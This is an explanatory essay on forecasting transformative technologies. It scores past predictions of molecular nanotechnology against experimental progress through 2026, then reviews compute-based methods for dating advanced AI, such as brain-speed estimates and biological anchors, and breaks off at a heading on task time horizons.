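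Calculated performance could still affect *T* indirectly. The more valuable the finished machine looks, the more governments and companies could gain by paying for research. Drexler also expected engineers to design products on computers before assemblers existed, so that years of quiet work might "erupt into hardware with unprecedented suddenness". Both arguments are reasonable, but funders will pay more only if they believe the calculations, and designing products in advance mostly shortens the wait between the first assembler and its useful products.

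### What the National Academies concluded

The National Research Council's committee had to consider whether people should believe the calculations. Congress had ordered the study in 2003, the year of Drexler's public dispute with the chemist Richard Smalley over whether assemblers could work. Drexler wrote in a 2010 blog post, *Molecular Manufacturing*, that a nanotechnology business association had successfully lobbied to change the bill's subject from "molecular manufacturing" to "molecular self-assembly". The committee looked at both subjects.

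The New Atlantis' *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution* reported that the committee heard from vocal sceptics and from supporters "convinced that its development is inevitable" at a workshop in February 2005. Keiper's *Molecules, machines and miracles* (2005) reported that Don Eigler, who had led the IBM team that spelled out the company's name in atoms, called molecular manufacturing "speculation" and "fantasy". David Berube, a scholar of communication, estimated that molecular manufacturing would take at least 50 years. The Foresight Institute's *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing, part 2* reported his estimate and added that everybody's estimate, including its own side's, was just a guess.

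In its 2006 report, the National Research Council committee accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, but it found his ideas hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key concepts in an experiment. It declined to predict error rates, speeds and efficiencies, and concluded that the best research paths "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It also pointed out that researchers can know from a model that a structure would be stable and still not know how to build it.

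It compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space travel by rocket, and with studies of space elevators made from carbon nanotubes. A rocket put the first satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and nobody has built a space elevator. Sound calculations may precede a technology by any length of time, so they are not enough to date its arrival.

Drexler read the report as good news. In his summary, the committee found that his analysis rested on accepted science and covered the major technical questions, but that only experiments could give reliable answers. He said it also found that research in this direction deserved support. He conceded that the report's tone was sceptical, but said that hasty readers would see errors where it described "work not yet done". Adam Keiper called this a fair summary in The New Atlantis in 2010.

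Drexler's account of the report is mostly fair, though it makes the committee sound keener than it was. The committee closed by describing the most appropriate kind of funding, which was for investigators who can produce experimental demonstrations. Drexler treated this as a call for a research programme. He then wrote, "The science is ready. The institutions are not." The first claim was his own. The committee had said that nobody could reliably predict how well the machines would work or which research would lead to them, and anyone trying to date the technology needs to know both.

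### The quantities that set the date

A forecaster estimating *T* would want to know which development path engineers will follow, how reliable their reactions will be, how they will make the tools, and how much money they will have. The forecasters knew little about any of these, and in most cases they said so.

In 1995 Nelson and Shipbaugh declined to offer a definitive road map. A project led by the Battelle Memorial Institute, with Drexler as its lead technical consultant, produced a roadmap in 2007, but many routes were still open. The working papers that the Foresight Institute (2007) published with it include separate papers on building diamond-like structures with scanning probes, growing patterned layers of atoms, and engineering proteins, DNA and precise ceramics. By 2010 Drexler was warning that the path would be neither short nor direct. In 2015 the specialists whom GiveWell interviewed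 still disagreed about where to start. Drexler, Richard Jones and the scientist Adam Marblestone favoured soft biological materials that assemble themselves, while the physicist Philip Moriarty was more enthusiastic about moving atoms with probes. Drexler imagined a sort of 3D printer made of biomolecules and working in liquid, which would lead by stages to harder machines. Phoenix's schedule starts from Merkle's hydrocarbon assembler, so it is little help in dating a project that starts with proteins.

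**Reliability.** Merkle estimated that an assembler would contain hundreds of millions or billions of atoms, all in the right place, so errors would have to be rarer than one in a billion. If each operation has a chance *e* of failing, the chance that *n* operations all succeed is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The error rates below are from Merkle's article in MIT Technology Review, except Drexler's calculated figure, which Freitas and Merkle report.

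| Process | Errors per operation | Operations before an error is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| A very good chemical reaction | 1 in 100 | 69 |
| A ribosome (the cell's protein builder) | 1 in 10,000 | About 6,900 |
| A cell copying its DNA, with error correction | 1 in 10⁹ | About 690 million |
| Drexler's robot arm, as calculated | 1 in 10¹⁵ | About 690 trillion |

Drexler's calculated error rate is ten trillion times lower than the chemist's. In the carbon-placing experiments of 2026, even the simplest step failed about once in fifteen attempts. Engineers could relax the requirement by changing the design. Merkle suggested building early machines from blocks of up to thousands of atoms. A machine of a billion atoms, built from blocks of a thousand, would take a million steps to assemble, so an error rate of one in a million would do as well as one in a billion would if the atoms were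 placed one at a time. Forecasters therefore didn't know how quickly reliability would improve or how reliable assembly had to be for the first useful machine.

Merkle described four molecular tools for building with carbon and hydrogen. One would pull a hydrogen atom off a surface to make that spot reactive, another would put a hydrogen back, and the other two would add carbon. In 1997 all four were proposals. They would need a molecular arm to hold them, and building one would seem to require another molecular arm. Merkle thought engineers could get around this by making the first arm with an improved microscope or by self-assembly. But microscopes took hours to arrange a few atoms. For an assembler to copy itself in a day using a few hundred million operations, each operation would have to take a fraction of a millisecond.

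Later designs tended to assume that the chemistry had been solved. Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) describes a complete factory and discusses how long it would take to duplicate itself, but "assumes that some such chemistry is possible in practice". That assumption is sensible for studying a factory, but a large part of forecasting a date is estimating how long it would take to get the chemistry working.

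Phoenix's fastest schedule needed a few billion dollars. Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that none of the federal research money for nanotechnology had gone to the kind Drexler proposed, or even to the basic experiments the 2006 committee had asked for. In 2013 the Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135, not all of it for this work, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194. The 2015 US budget included more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology in general.

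In 2015 Drexler and Phoenix told GiveWell that people might still develop a transformative form of the technology within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Jones, Moriarty and Marblestone all expected it to take longer. The forecasts differed because of a disagreement about how much money could achieve. Drexler blamed the slow progress on a lack of consensus about whether the technology was feasible and how to reach it. Jones thought the science was very hard, although he agreed that ambitious projects had trouble getting funds. He estimated that $150 million over ten years would significantly grow the field. Drexler's view implies that the date depends largely on when someone funds the work, whereas on Jones's view a government could have spent Phoenix's few billion dollars in 2002 and still had no assembler by 2010.

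## How did the nanotechnology dates turn out?

By December 2026 nobody had built an assembler or a nanofactory, so every forecast of one by then was wrong. Drexler blames a loss of funding, while his critic Richard Jones blames the difficulty of the science. A Canadian company's experiments in 2025 and 2026 gave some support to both explanations.

### The forecasts and their results

In August 1995 *Wired* magazine asked five researchers when the first molecular assembler would arrive. The chemist Richard Smalley said 2000, the chemist Robert Birge 2005, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall 2010, Drexler 2015 and the materials scientist Donald Brenner 2025, for a mean of 2011. Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, gave the earliest date but later became the assembler's best-known critic. He may have had a much simpler machine in mind, but we can't tell from the year alone.

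The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), which Phoenix founded with Mike Treder, gave dates for three levels of confidence. In *Turn on the Nanotech High Beams*, Treder (2005) wrote that general-purpose molecular manufacturing "appears to be inevitable" and that it might arrive by 2010, likely would by 2015 and almost certainly would by 2020. In *CRN at Five Years Old*, Treder (2008) changed those dates to 2010–2015, 2015–2020 and 2020–2025.

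In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology in about 2025. In the 2024 sequel, he expected nanorobots to work inside the brain in the 2030s. Mihail Roco, the main architect of the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), gave a more official timetable in Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future* (2006). Its last stage, "molecular nanosystems", was to begin after 2015–2020.

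The table scores these forecasts and some from earlier years. Unless a row lists a different milestone, a machine that builds useful products by mechanosynthesis under programmed control would fulfill the forecast.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Assemblers spread across the world in 10–50 years (1996–2036) | Open |
| Smalley, 1995 | 2000 | Missed |
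| Birge, 1995 | 2005 | Missed |
| Hall, 1995 | 2010 | Missed |
| Drexler, 1995 | 2015 | Missed |
| Brenner, 1995 | 2025 | Missed |
| Phoenix, 2002 | Likely by 2017 | Missed |
| Phoenix, 2002 | Almost certain by 2032 | Open |
| Treder, 2005 | Likely by 2015, almost certain by 2020 | Both missed |
| Berube, 2005 | At least 50 years away | Right so far |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | About 2025 | Missed |
| Roco, 2006 | Molecular nanosystems after 2015–2020 | No end date, so it can't miss |
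| Treder, 2008 | More plausible by 2015–2020, almost certain by 2020–2025 | Both missed |
| Drexler and Phoenix, 2014–15 | Possible within a decade, given investment and an agreed path | Condition not met |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Nanorobots in the brain in the 2030s | Open |

The next fixed date is Phoenix's 2032. The sceptics have been more accurate so far, but their forecasts were easier to get right, because a forecast that nothing will happen soon comes true whenever a field moves slowly, whatever the cause. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014), for example, Marblestone called it extremely unlikely that the dangers of molecular manufacturing would arise within ten years, and by August 2024 they hadn't.

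The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published its founding positions in 2003. In 2008 it moved its dates about five years later, so it still expected the technology to be about as far off as it had at the start. Treder didn't name an assumption that had failed. He said mainstream scientists had gone from "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so", and he took the narrowing gap between their view and the Center's as a sign that uncertainty was disappearing. He cited no survey. Even if he was right about the trend, two sets of guesses can move closer together without either side having measured any progress.

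His 2005 case for urgency had a similar weakness. He described a race between nations, listing Japan, China, India, Russia and others with well-funded programmes. But he also said in the same essay that most work called nanotechnology wasn't nanotechnology in the original sense, so by his own account these countries were mostly pursuing something else.

Roco forecast four stages of nanotechnology. The first was passive materials, such as the zinc oxide particles in sunscreen, and the second was structures that change in use, such as particles that release a drug only when they reach diseased tissue. Systems of many nanostructures would follow from about 2010. In the last stage, single molecules would serve as separate devices, as proteins do in a cell, but faster and in a wider range of conditions. The early stages have gone reasonably well. Messenger RNA vaccines for covid, for instance,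 carry the RNA in fatty particles that change their electric charge inside the cell and release it. Chemists have also made molecular motors and small machines from DNA, though these remain laboratory devices. None of the four stages needs a nanofactory, so reaching them all would not fulfil the other forecasts.

### Lost funding or hard science?

Drexler gave his explanation in a 2004 article, "Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding". He argued that Feynman's vision had made nanotechnology famous, and that researchers in many fields then adopted the word for any small-scale work. In his account, the leaders of this new coalition feared that public alarm about self-replicating machines would threaten their grants, so they redefined the field to exclude the idea that had started it. The lobbying he described over the 2003 nanotechnology bill would be one step in that process.

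Marblestone gave Open Philanthropy a similar account, but warned that he was not an expert on the history. As he understood it, the vision of general-purpose molecular manufacturing had inspired the NNI, but the programme turned away from it amid fears of "nano-bots" and grey goo. It mainly funded small, separate projects in chemistry and materials science, such as new kinds of nanoparticle, and neglected the engineering of whole systems. Many scientists avoided molecular manufacturing because being associated with speculation and alarm could hurt their careers.

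Marblestone added that the basic tools and knowledge for molecular manufacturing didn't exist in 2003, which he thought might also have pushed the NNI toward other work. This is closer to Jones's explanation. Jones accepts that rigid molecular machines would break no law of physics, but he expects nanoscale conditions to be hostile to them. At room temperature, jostling molecules make it hard to keep the close tolerances that ordinary machinery depends on. Living cells have machines that exploit this jostling. Jones told GiveWell that organisms prove nanoscale machines are possible, but that manufactured ones were unlikely to outperform organisms at the tasks organisms already do.

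GiveWell's 2015 review drew mainly on interviews with both men and with Marblestone, Phoenix and Philip Moriarty. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the review, disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford. He also relied heavily on Drexler's perspective because so few other people had worked on the subject. Still, he found more agreement than the public quarrel would suggest. The interviewees generally thought that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was feasible in principle, but they disagreed about which form and how hard it would be.

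The history alone can't settle whether scientific difficulty or lack of funding explains the lack of progress, because both funding and results were missing. A 2004 report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, quoted by GiveWell, said it knew of no agency-funded research on mechanical assemblers and no practical experimental progress over some twenty years. It concluded that "the reason is simple" and cited scientific difficulty. Drexler could accept both facts and attribute the lack of progress to the lack of funding.

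Lost funding excuses some of the missed dates better than others. Drexler gave *Wired* his date of 2015 before the NNI existed, so he can say he expected support that never came. Treder can't say this about the 2005 forecast, because by then the NNI had been running for about four years and the 2003 act was law. Anyone who wrote "almost certainly" at that point already had to allow for the lack of government support, and the same is true of the 2008 revision.

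### The argument with Smalley

Smalley did more than anyone to make the idea disreputable among chemists. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* traces the quarrel to his article in the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American*, which he wrote in response to public fear of grey goo. His first objection was that an assembler would have to control perhaps a dozen atoms at once, because the atoms around a bond shift as it forms. It would need a separate finger for each atom, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. His second objection was that the fingers would be sticky, so an atom might stay bonded to the finger carrying it.

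Drexler replied that no assembler he had proposed used such fingers. The tool would hold one reactive group by an ordinary chemical bond, and the workpiece's own bonds would hold everything else in place. Enzymes also carry out reactions without fingers.

Their last exchange appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley now took up the comparison with enzymes, pointing out that they work in water and that nobody can make silicon or steel that way. He argued that without something like an enzyme, no one could get precise chemistry by pushing two molecular objects together along a few directions. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would need neither enzymes nor a solvent, because machinery would bring the molecules together in the right position.

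Neither man had an experiment that could decide whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, and nobody GiveWell interviewed suggested that their exchange had settled the question. But Smalley's last argument was specific enough to test. It would be wrong if someone could push a molecule in a straight line towards a chosen spot, with no liquid present, and reliably get the intended bond.

There was already some evidence in 2003, when Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan reported that they had removed single silicon atoms from a surface, and put atoms back, by pressing with the tip of an atomic force microscope. However, they could do this with only one element and had little control over the tip.

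### The inverted microscope

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal tip about a nanometre above a surface and applies a voltage. Electrons cross the gap by a quantum effect called tunnelling. The current falls steeply as the gap widens, so the instrument can map the heights of individual atoms. It can also push atoms around. The tip is a problem for chemistry because it acts like a reagent, but experimenters usually don't know exactly which atoms are at the end of it, and their arrangement can change whenever the tip touches something.

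In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa got round this by swapping the two sides. Their probe is a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall. Heating it to 1,200°C leaves a clean, flat terrace at the top, tens of nanometres across, and this terrace is the workpiece. The tool molecules stand on the silicon surface opposite. Each has three legs and a rigid cage that holds up the iodine-capped pair of carbon atoms.

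When the broad probe passes over one of these molecules, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and images the probe. The same molecule can then act as a reagent. All the molecules have the same known structure, and the operator can change tools by moving to the next one.

The team first used the method to remove hydrogen. The operator picks a hydrogen atom on the probe, raises the voltage until the iodine comes off the molecule, and lines up the exposed carbon with the chosen hydrogen. The operator then sets the voltage to zero, so that no current can drive the reaction, and moves the probe straight towards the molecule. The first approach is 200 picometres, and each later one goes 50 picometres further. At a larger separation, the team calculated, the hydrogen would have to cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts, which is too high at such low temperatures. The barrier shrinks as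 the surfaces approach and finally vanishes. In the trial Barrera and colleagues illustrate, the hydrogen moved across at 350 picometres. The procedure worked in 27 of 28 trials.

### Four transfers in a row

Cowie and colleagues used the same molecule and the same stepwise approach for the carbon transfers they reported in May 2026. They had removed two hydrogen atoms from the capped surface, leaving two reactive silicon atoms. As the probe approached, the carbon pair bonded to one of them. As the probe pulled back, the bond between the carbon and the tool's germanium atom broke, and the pair's free end swung over and attached to the other silicon atom.

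Bond strengths alone would not have predicted this transfer. The team calculated a strength of 5.20 electronvolts for the bond that had to break and 5.14 for the new bond that had to hold, so if anything the carbon should have stayed on the tool. A fuller simulation of the moving atoms did reproduce the transfer. This is a small example of why the National Research Council's committee wanted experiments before it would trust calculated error rates.

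The longest test was a sequence of four transfers, which ended with two chains of four carbon atoms side by side:

| Transfer | Structure after it | Successes | Yield | Chance that every transfer so far worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 93% |
| 2 | Two pairs side by side | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91% |
| 3 | A chain of four beside a pair | 45 of 49 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | Two chains of four | 27 of 32 | 84% | 70% |

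The last column multiplies the yields, which assumes they are independent. This is fair here because each yield counts only attempts that started from the correct structure. The small sample for the fourth transfer matters more, because its true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 68% to 93%, which by itself would put the whole sequence between about 57% and 78%.

Seventy per cent is good enough for an experiment, because the team can simply start again elsewhere. It is hopeless for a long job. At 93% per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps without a failure is

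0.93¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0007

or about 0.07%. An even chance of finishing 100 steps would take a yield of 99.3%, and Merkle's assembler would need hundreds of millions of correct placements.

This calculation treats every failure as fatal. If a machine could instead spot each failure, undo it perfectly and try again, 100 steps at 93% per step would take about 108 attempts on average. A 93% yield could therefore be nearly useless or nearly sufficient, depending on error correction. The inverted microscope already lets the operator check for failures by looking at the site after every step. Undoing them is harder, because a machine can't reliably repair damage that nobody can identify. Of the 24 failures in the four-step tests, nine pulled a hydrogen atom off the surface, and eleven left odd features that the team couldn't trace to a cause.

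The fourth transfer failed in the same way more than once. The incoming carbon may have bonded to the neighbouring finished chain instead of its target, or the new chain may have bonded to that neighbour. If crowding caused these failures, yields could get worse as structures get denser, and any solid structure would be very dense.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, the companion paper from June 2026, shows how much surface preparation matters. On bare silicon, with no hydrogen to cap the other sites, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the other attempts, it pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team could hit a planned target for only about five steps in a row.

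The team then redesigned the tool, replacing the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortening the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time, in 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. That record is still consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 2%, but it is much better than succeeding about half the time. The team used the tool to cut an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten atoms. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they went back and picked it up, a first, simple case of error correction.

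### How far this is from a nanofactory

The experiments refute the strong form of Smalley's argument. The probe moved in a straight line in a vacuum and made the intended bond more than nine times in ten. The tool held its carbon and then released it. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary for people interested in cryonics, concludes that fat and sticky fingers turned out to be "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions", at least in these limited systems. That conclusion is right, although its readers have a stake in it because they hope such machines will one day repair frozen patients.

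Smalley was still right that pushing is not enough. On bare silicon, the same push gave mixed results. The high yields came from preparing a site that allowed only one good outcome, or from building a tool that strongly favoured one reaction. Each new kind of bond may need its own chemistry, and nobody knows how many kinds a useful machine would require. Merkle's four tools of 1997 give a rough measure of progress. CBN has shown that one tool can remove hydrogen and add carbon on silicon, but it has not reported putting a hydrogen atom back or building diamond.

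The biggest carbon pattern so far has 18 atoms, far short of the roughly 4 million in the robot arm in *Nanosystems*. If the team placed two atoms a minute without stopping or making a mistake, the arm would take almost four years. Each transfer also uses up a tool, so they would need two million fresh molecules or some way to reload them. The assembly also depends on a room-sized instrument that no one could make by mechanosynthesis. In a comment on the Hacker News post *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Silicon* (gene-h, 2026), a user called jeremybarton, apparently the co-author Jeremy Barton, wrote that the question of whether it can be done was settled. He said the next problem was to get "LOTS of manipulators", which he admitted people are not very good at building.

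In 2005, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought digital control of molecular assembly was close. Even if the 2026 experiments count as that step, it took another twenty years. The center's dates depended on the next step, a system that builds more of itself.

No outside laboratory is known to have repeated the work. The company treats its data as intellectual property, though it invites reasonable requests from academics, and other groups would need its custom-made molecules and probes. In July 2026, *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026) described another way to make the same carbon structures, by using electrons to break down gas molecules on silicon. The result helps confirm that the team has identified its carbon pairs correctly, but it comes from the same company, and the gas molecules land at random. In September, AZoNano's *Scientists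 Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. Such automation could speed up the work, but the Oak Ridge project didn't replicate the company's results.

Biostasis reports, citing conference abstracts, that CBN's next step is to place carbon groups that include hydrogen. These groups have two different ends, so the team will have to control their orientation as well as their position.

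### What would separate the explanations

The ideal test of Drexler's explanation would be to fund the work properly and see what happens. A project at the Canadian Bank Note Company (CBN), which makes passports and currency, comes closest. CBN bought Nanofactory Corporation in 2017. The chemist Damian Allis had joined Nanofactory in 2008, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* (Henderson, 2019) described a five-year, C$220 million project to commercialise the technology, which was about US$170 million at the time. The federal government contributed C$40 million, and BetaKit reported that CBN would provide the other C$180 million.

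That is a little more than the $150 million Jones had said would significantly grow the field, and less than a tenth of what Phoenix wanted for an assembler. The five years ended in 2024. The company published its first paper on molecular tools in August 2025, and the first carbon transfers followed in 2026, but no product is on sale.

This record partly supports each side. It supports Drexler's view that neglect held the field back, because scattered academic groups with little money for this purpose had gone decades without building up a carbon structure in this way, and a focused team with a large budget did it within about seven years of the 2019 announcement. But the project overran, and it produced a few reliable reactions instead of the commercial technology its backers had hoped for. On that evidence, it's hard to believe that a government could have had a working assembler five to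 eight years after 2002, even with ten times the money.

An earlier attempt also suggests that the work was hard. In 2008 Moriarty won a five-year British fellowship to test reactions that Freitas and Merkle had designed on computers for building with carbon on diamond. So the taboo wasn't complete, at least in Britain. The group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms with a microscope tip, but it didn't build carbon structures on diamond. One of its papers, from 2012, is about how the state of the tip affects the images, a problem CBN later avoided by turning the microscope round.

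Protein engineering was the first step in Drexler's 1986 plan, and it never carried a stigma. It has been generously funded, and work on protein design earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Researchers can now design many proteins that fold as intended, but nobody has used them to build the tougher machines that were supposed to come next. Jones doubts that step, so he would expect this result. Drexler could reply that hardly any protein engineers have attempted it, and that a well-funded field can still neglect one goal.

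Attempts by other laboratories would provide better evidence. If a university group with an ordinary budget could repeat the carbon transfers within a year or two, and then extend them, the long delay would look more like neglect. If several well-funded teams tried and all got stuck at a few dozen atoms, Jones would have the better explanation. Yields on longer sequences would also help, because the kind of difficulty Jones expects should cause new failures each time the structures get bigger.

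## How is a date for advanced AI worked out?

Forecasters of AI have had an advantage over forecasters of nanofactories, because they could measure something that seemed to limit their technology. Computing power has grown fairly steadily for decades, and AI programs have generally improved with it. If forecasters also knew how much computing power an advanced AI needs, they could get a date from the same formula that others applied to shrinking chip wires:

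years needed = doubling time × log₂(amount required / amount available now)

Since the 1990s, forecasters have used three quantities in this calculation: the speed of the brain, the number of operations needed to train an AI model, and the length of the tasks that AI can finish. Each time, they could measure the amount available but had to guess at least part of the amount required. AI may now be shortening the doubling time, so forecasters have to estimate that effect too.

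### Matching the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power. He began with the retina because engineers had partly reproduced what it does. He estimated that it detects edges or movement at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions for each detection, so it would need a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

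Counting synapses gives a much higher figure. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and got roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. He treated this as an upper bound because neurons often fire in large groups, which makes some of their signals redundant. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008, and the upper bound between about 2015 and 2024. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines.

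The two brain estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, yet the dates differ by only 11 to 16 years. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, so its effect on the date depends on how fast computers improve:

| Error in the brain estimate | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 5 years | 8.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 15 years | 25 years |

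This made the method seem robust, because forecasters could be badly wrong about the brain and still get roughly the right decade, as long as computers kept improving quickly.

The date depends heavily on the assumed budget. Moravec wrote that the biggest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS (millions of instructions a second), against the 100 million he thought a mind needed. Starting from 3 million and doubling every 18 months, they would reach 100 million in about 2006. But Moravec thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when real people were plentiful, so he based his forecast on when the hardware would cost $1,000. If $1,000 bought 200 MIPS in 1998, that would take 19 doublings, or until about 2026, which is consistent with his prediction of the 2020s.

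So a doubtful judgement about what people would pay for moved the date by twenty years. In the same paper, Moravec expected big computers at a factory to train robots' programs, which the makers would copy into "myriads of individual robots". If a company can copy a trained mind, it can afford to spend far more than $1,000 on training the first one. In a related exchange, Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the pace of AI progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or the largest one available. If it depends on the typical one, Hanson pointed out, we could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest.

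Kurzweil's brain estimate was between the other two. According to the Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he put the requirement at 10¹⁶ calculations a second and used the chip industry's projections to predict that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by around 2020. He expected that by the end of the 2020s a computer would pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to be mistaken for a person.

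AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his better-known date of 2045 for the singularity as a hardware trend combined with a further guess about how much machine computation would transform society. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s. If the world spent $10¹² a year at that price, it would add 10³⁵ calculations a second each year, a billion times the capacity of ten billion human brains. The calculation doesn't show why the threshold should be a billion rather than a thousand or a trillion. The price of computing would also have to fall startlingly fast, halving about every five months for more than a decade, because Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy only 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s.

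All three men assumed that the software would be ready at about the same time as the hardware, or soon after. Moravec assumed this because AI programs had usually improved when researchers got faster machines. Bostrom expected neuroscientists to work out the brain's learning rules, perhaps as few as two or three, and Kurzweil thought that brain scans would supply the design. Other researchers thought hardware was not the constraint. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, believed in the 1970s that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Such breakthroughs can't be dated by extrapolating a trend, as improvements in hardware can.

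### Biological anchors

A computer that matches the brain's speed might be able to run a mind, but someone would still have to train the mind. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the cost of the training in a draft report of over 200 pages, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked when a developer could afford the training compute for it, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). As the research institute Epoch AI explains in a guide to the report, the compute a developer can afford is a product of three things:

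effective training compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency starts at 1 in 2020 and rises as researchers learn to get the same result from fewer operations.

Cotra used six biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate the requirement. Three of them are based on a neural network about as powerful as a brain. They differ in how much data the network needs to process before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Cotra measured this "horizon" in the time a person would take to absorb the same data.

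| Anchor | What training has to match | Typical estimate, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
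| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

To estimate how much computing would be affordable, Cotra assumed that its price would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country. The calculation gave about an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

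The anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude, but in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander writes that the estimate barely changes if you delete all of them except a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. The growth rate affects the date much more. Alexander compares the effective-compute growth that Cotra's method assumed, about 3.6-fold a year, with Epoch AI's later figure of 10.7-fold. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor was 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. At a steady 3.6-fold a year, developers would reach it in about 21 years, in 2041. At 10.7-fold, they would reach it in 11 years, in 2031.

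Most of the difference comes from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% that Cotra assumed. She had started from one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She then slowed the rate because she thought researchers find it easier to optimise for narrow benchmarks than for a whole transformative system. Cotra warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input. She thought the horizon length was the biggest source of uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of computing instead of ranges, which made its final probabilities overconfident.

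Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the date depends on three things: how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph, but Yudkowsky thought they knew almost nothing about the third, and that ignorance of any one of the three was enough to ruin the forecast. He also expected the first AGI to come from a different method than the one whose computing needs Cotra had estimated, in which case her estimate would not apply to it.

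Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on his blog Cold Takes, that the method sets an upper bound on the date. As he reads it, the method estimates the cost of building transformative AI by one brute-force route. If developers can afford that route by 2050, somebody will probably have built transformative AI by then, by that route or a cheaper one. A new way of building AI would make the true date earlier, so it is no objection to an upper bound.

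The reply works only if the brute-force route can produce advanced AI. Yudkowsky doubted that it could, and suspected that a much larger version of GPT-3 trained in the same way would stop improving at about the level expected of GPT-4. In 2026 Alexander thought that scaling had mostly held up and that no new paradigm had been needed so far. That is good evidence for Cotra's choice of route, but it doesn't make the median a good date to plan by, because a correct upper bound can still be twenty years too late.

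### Extending the time horizon

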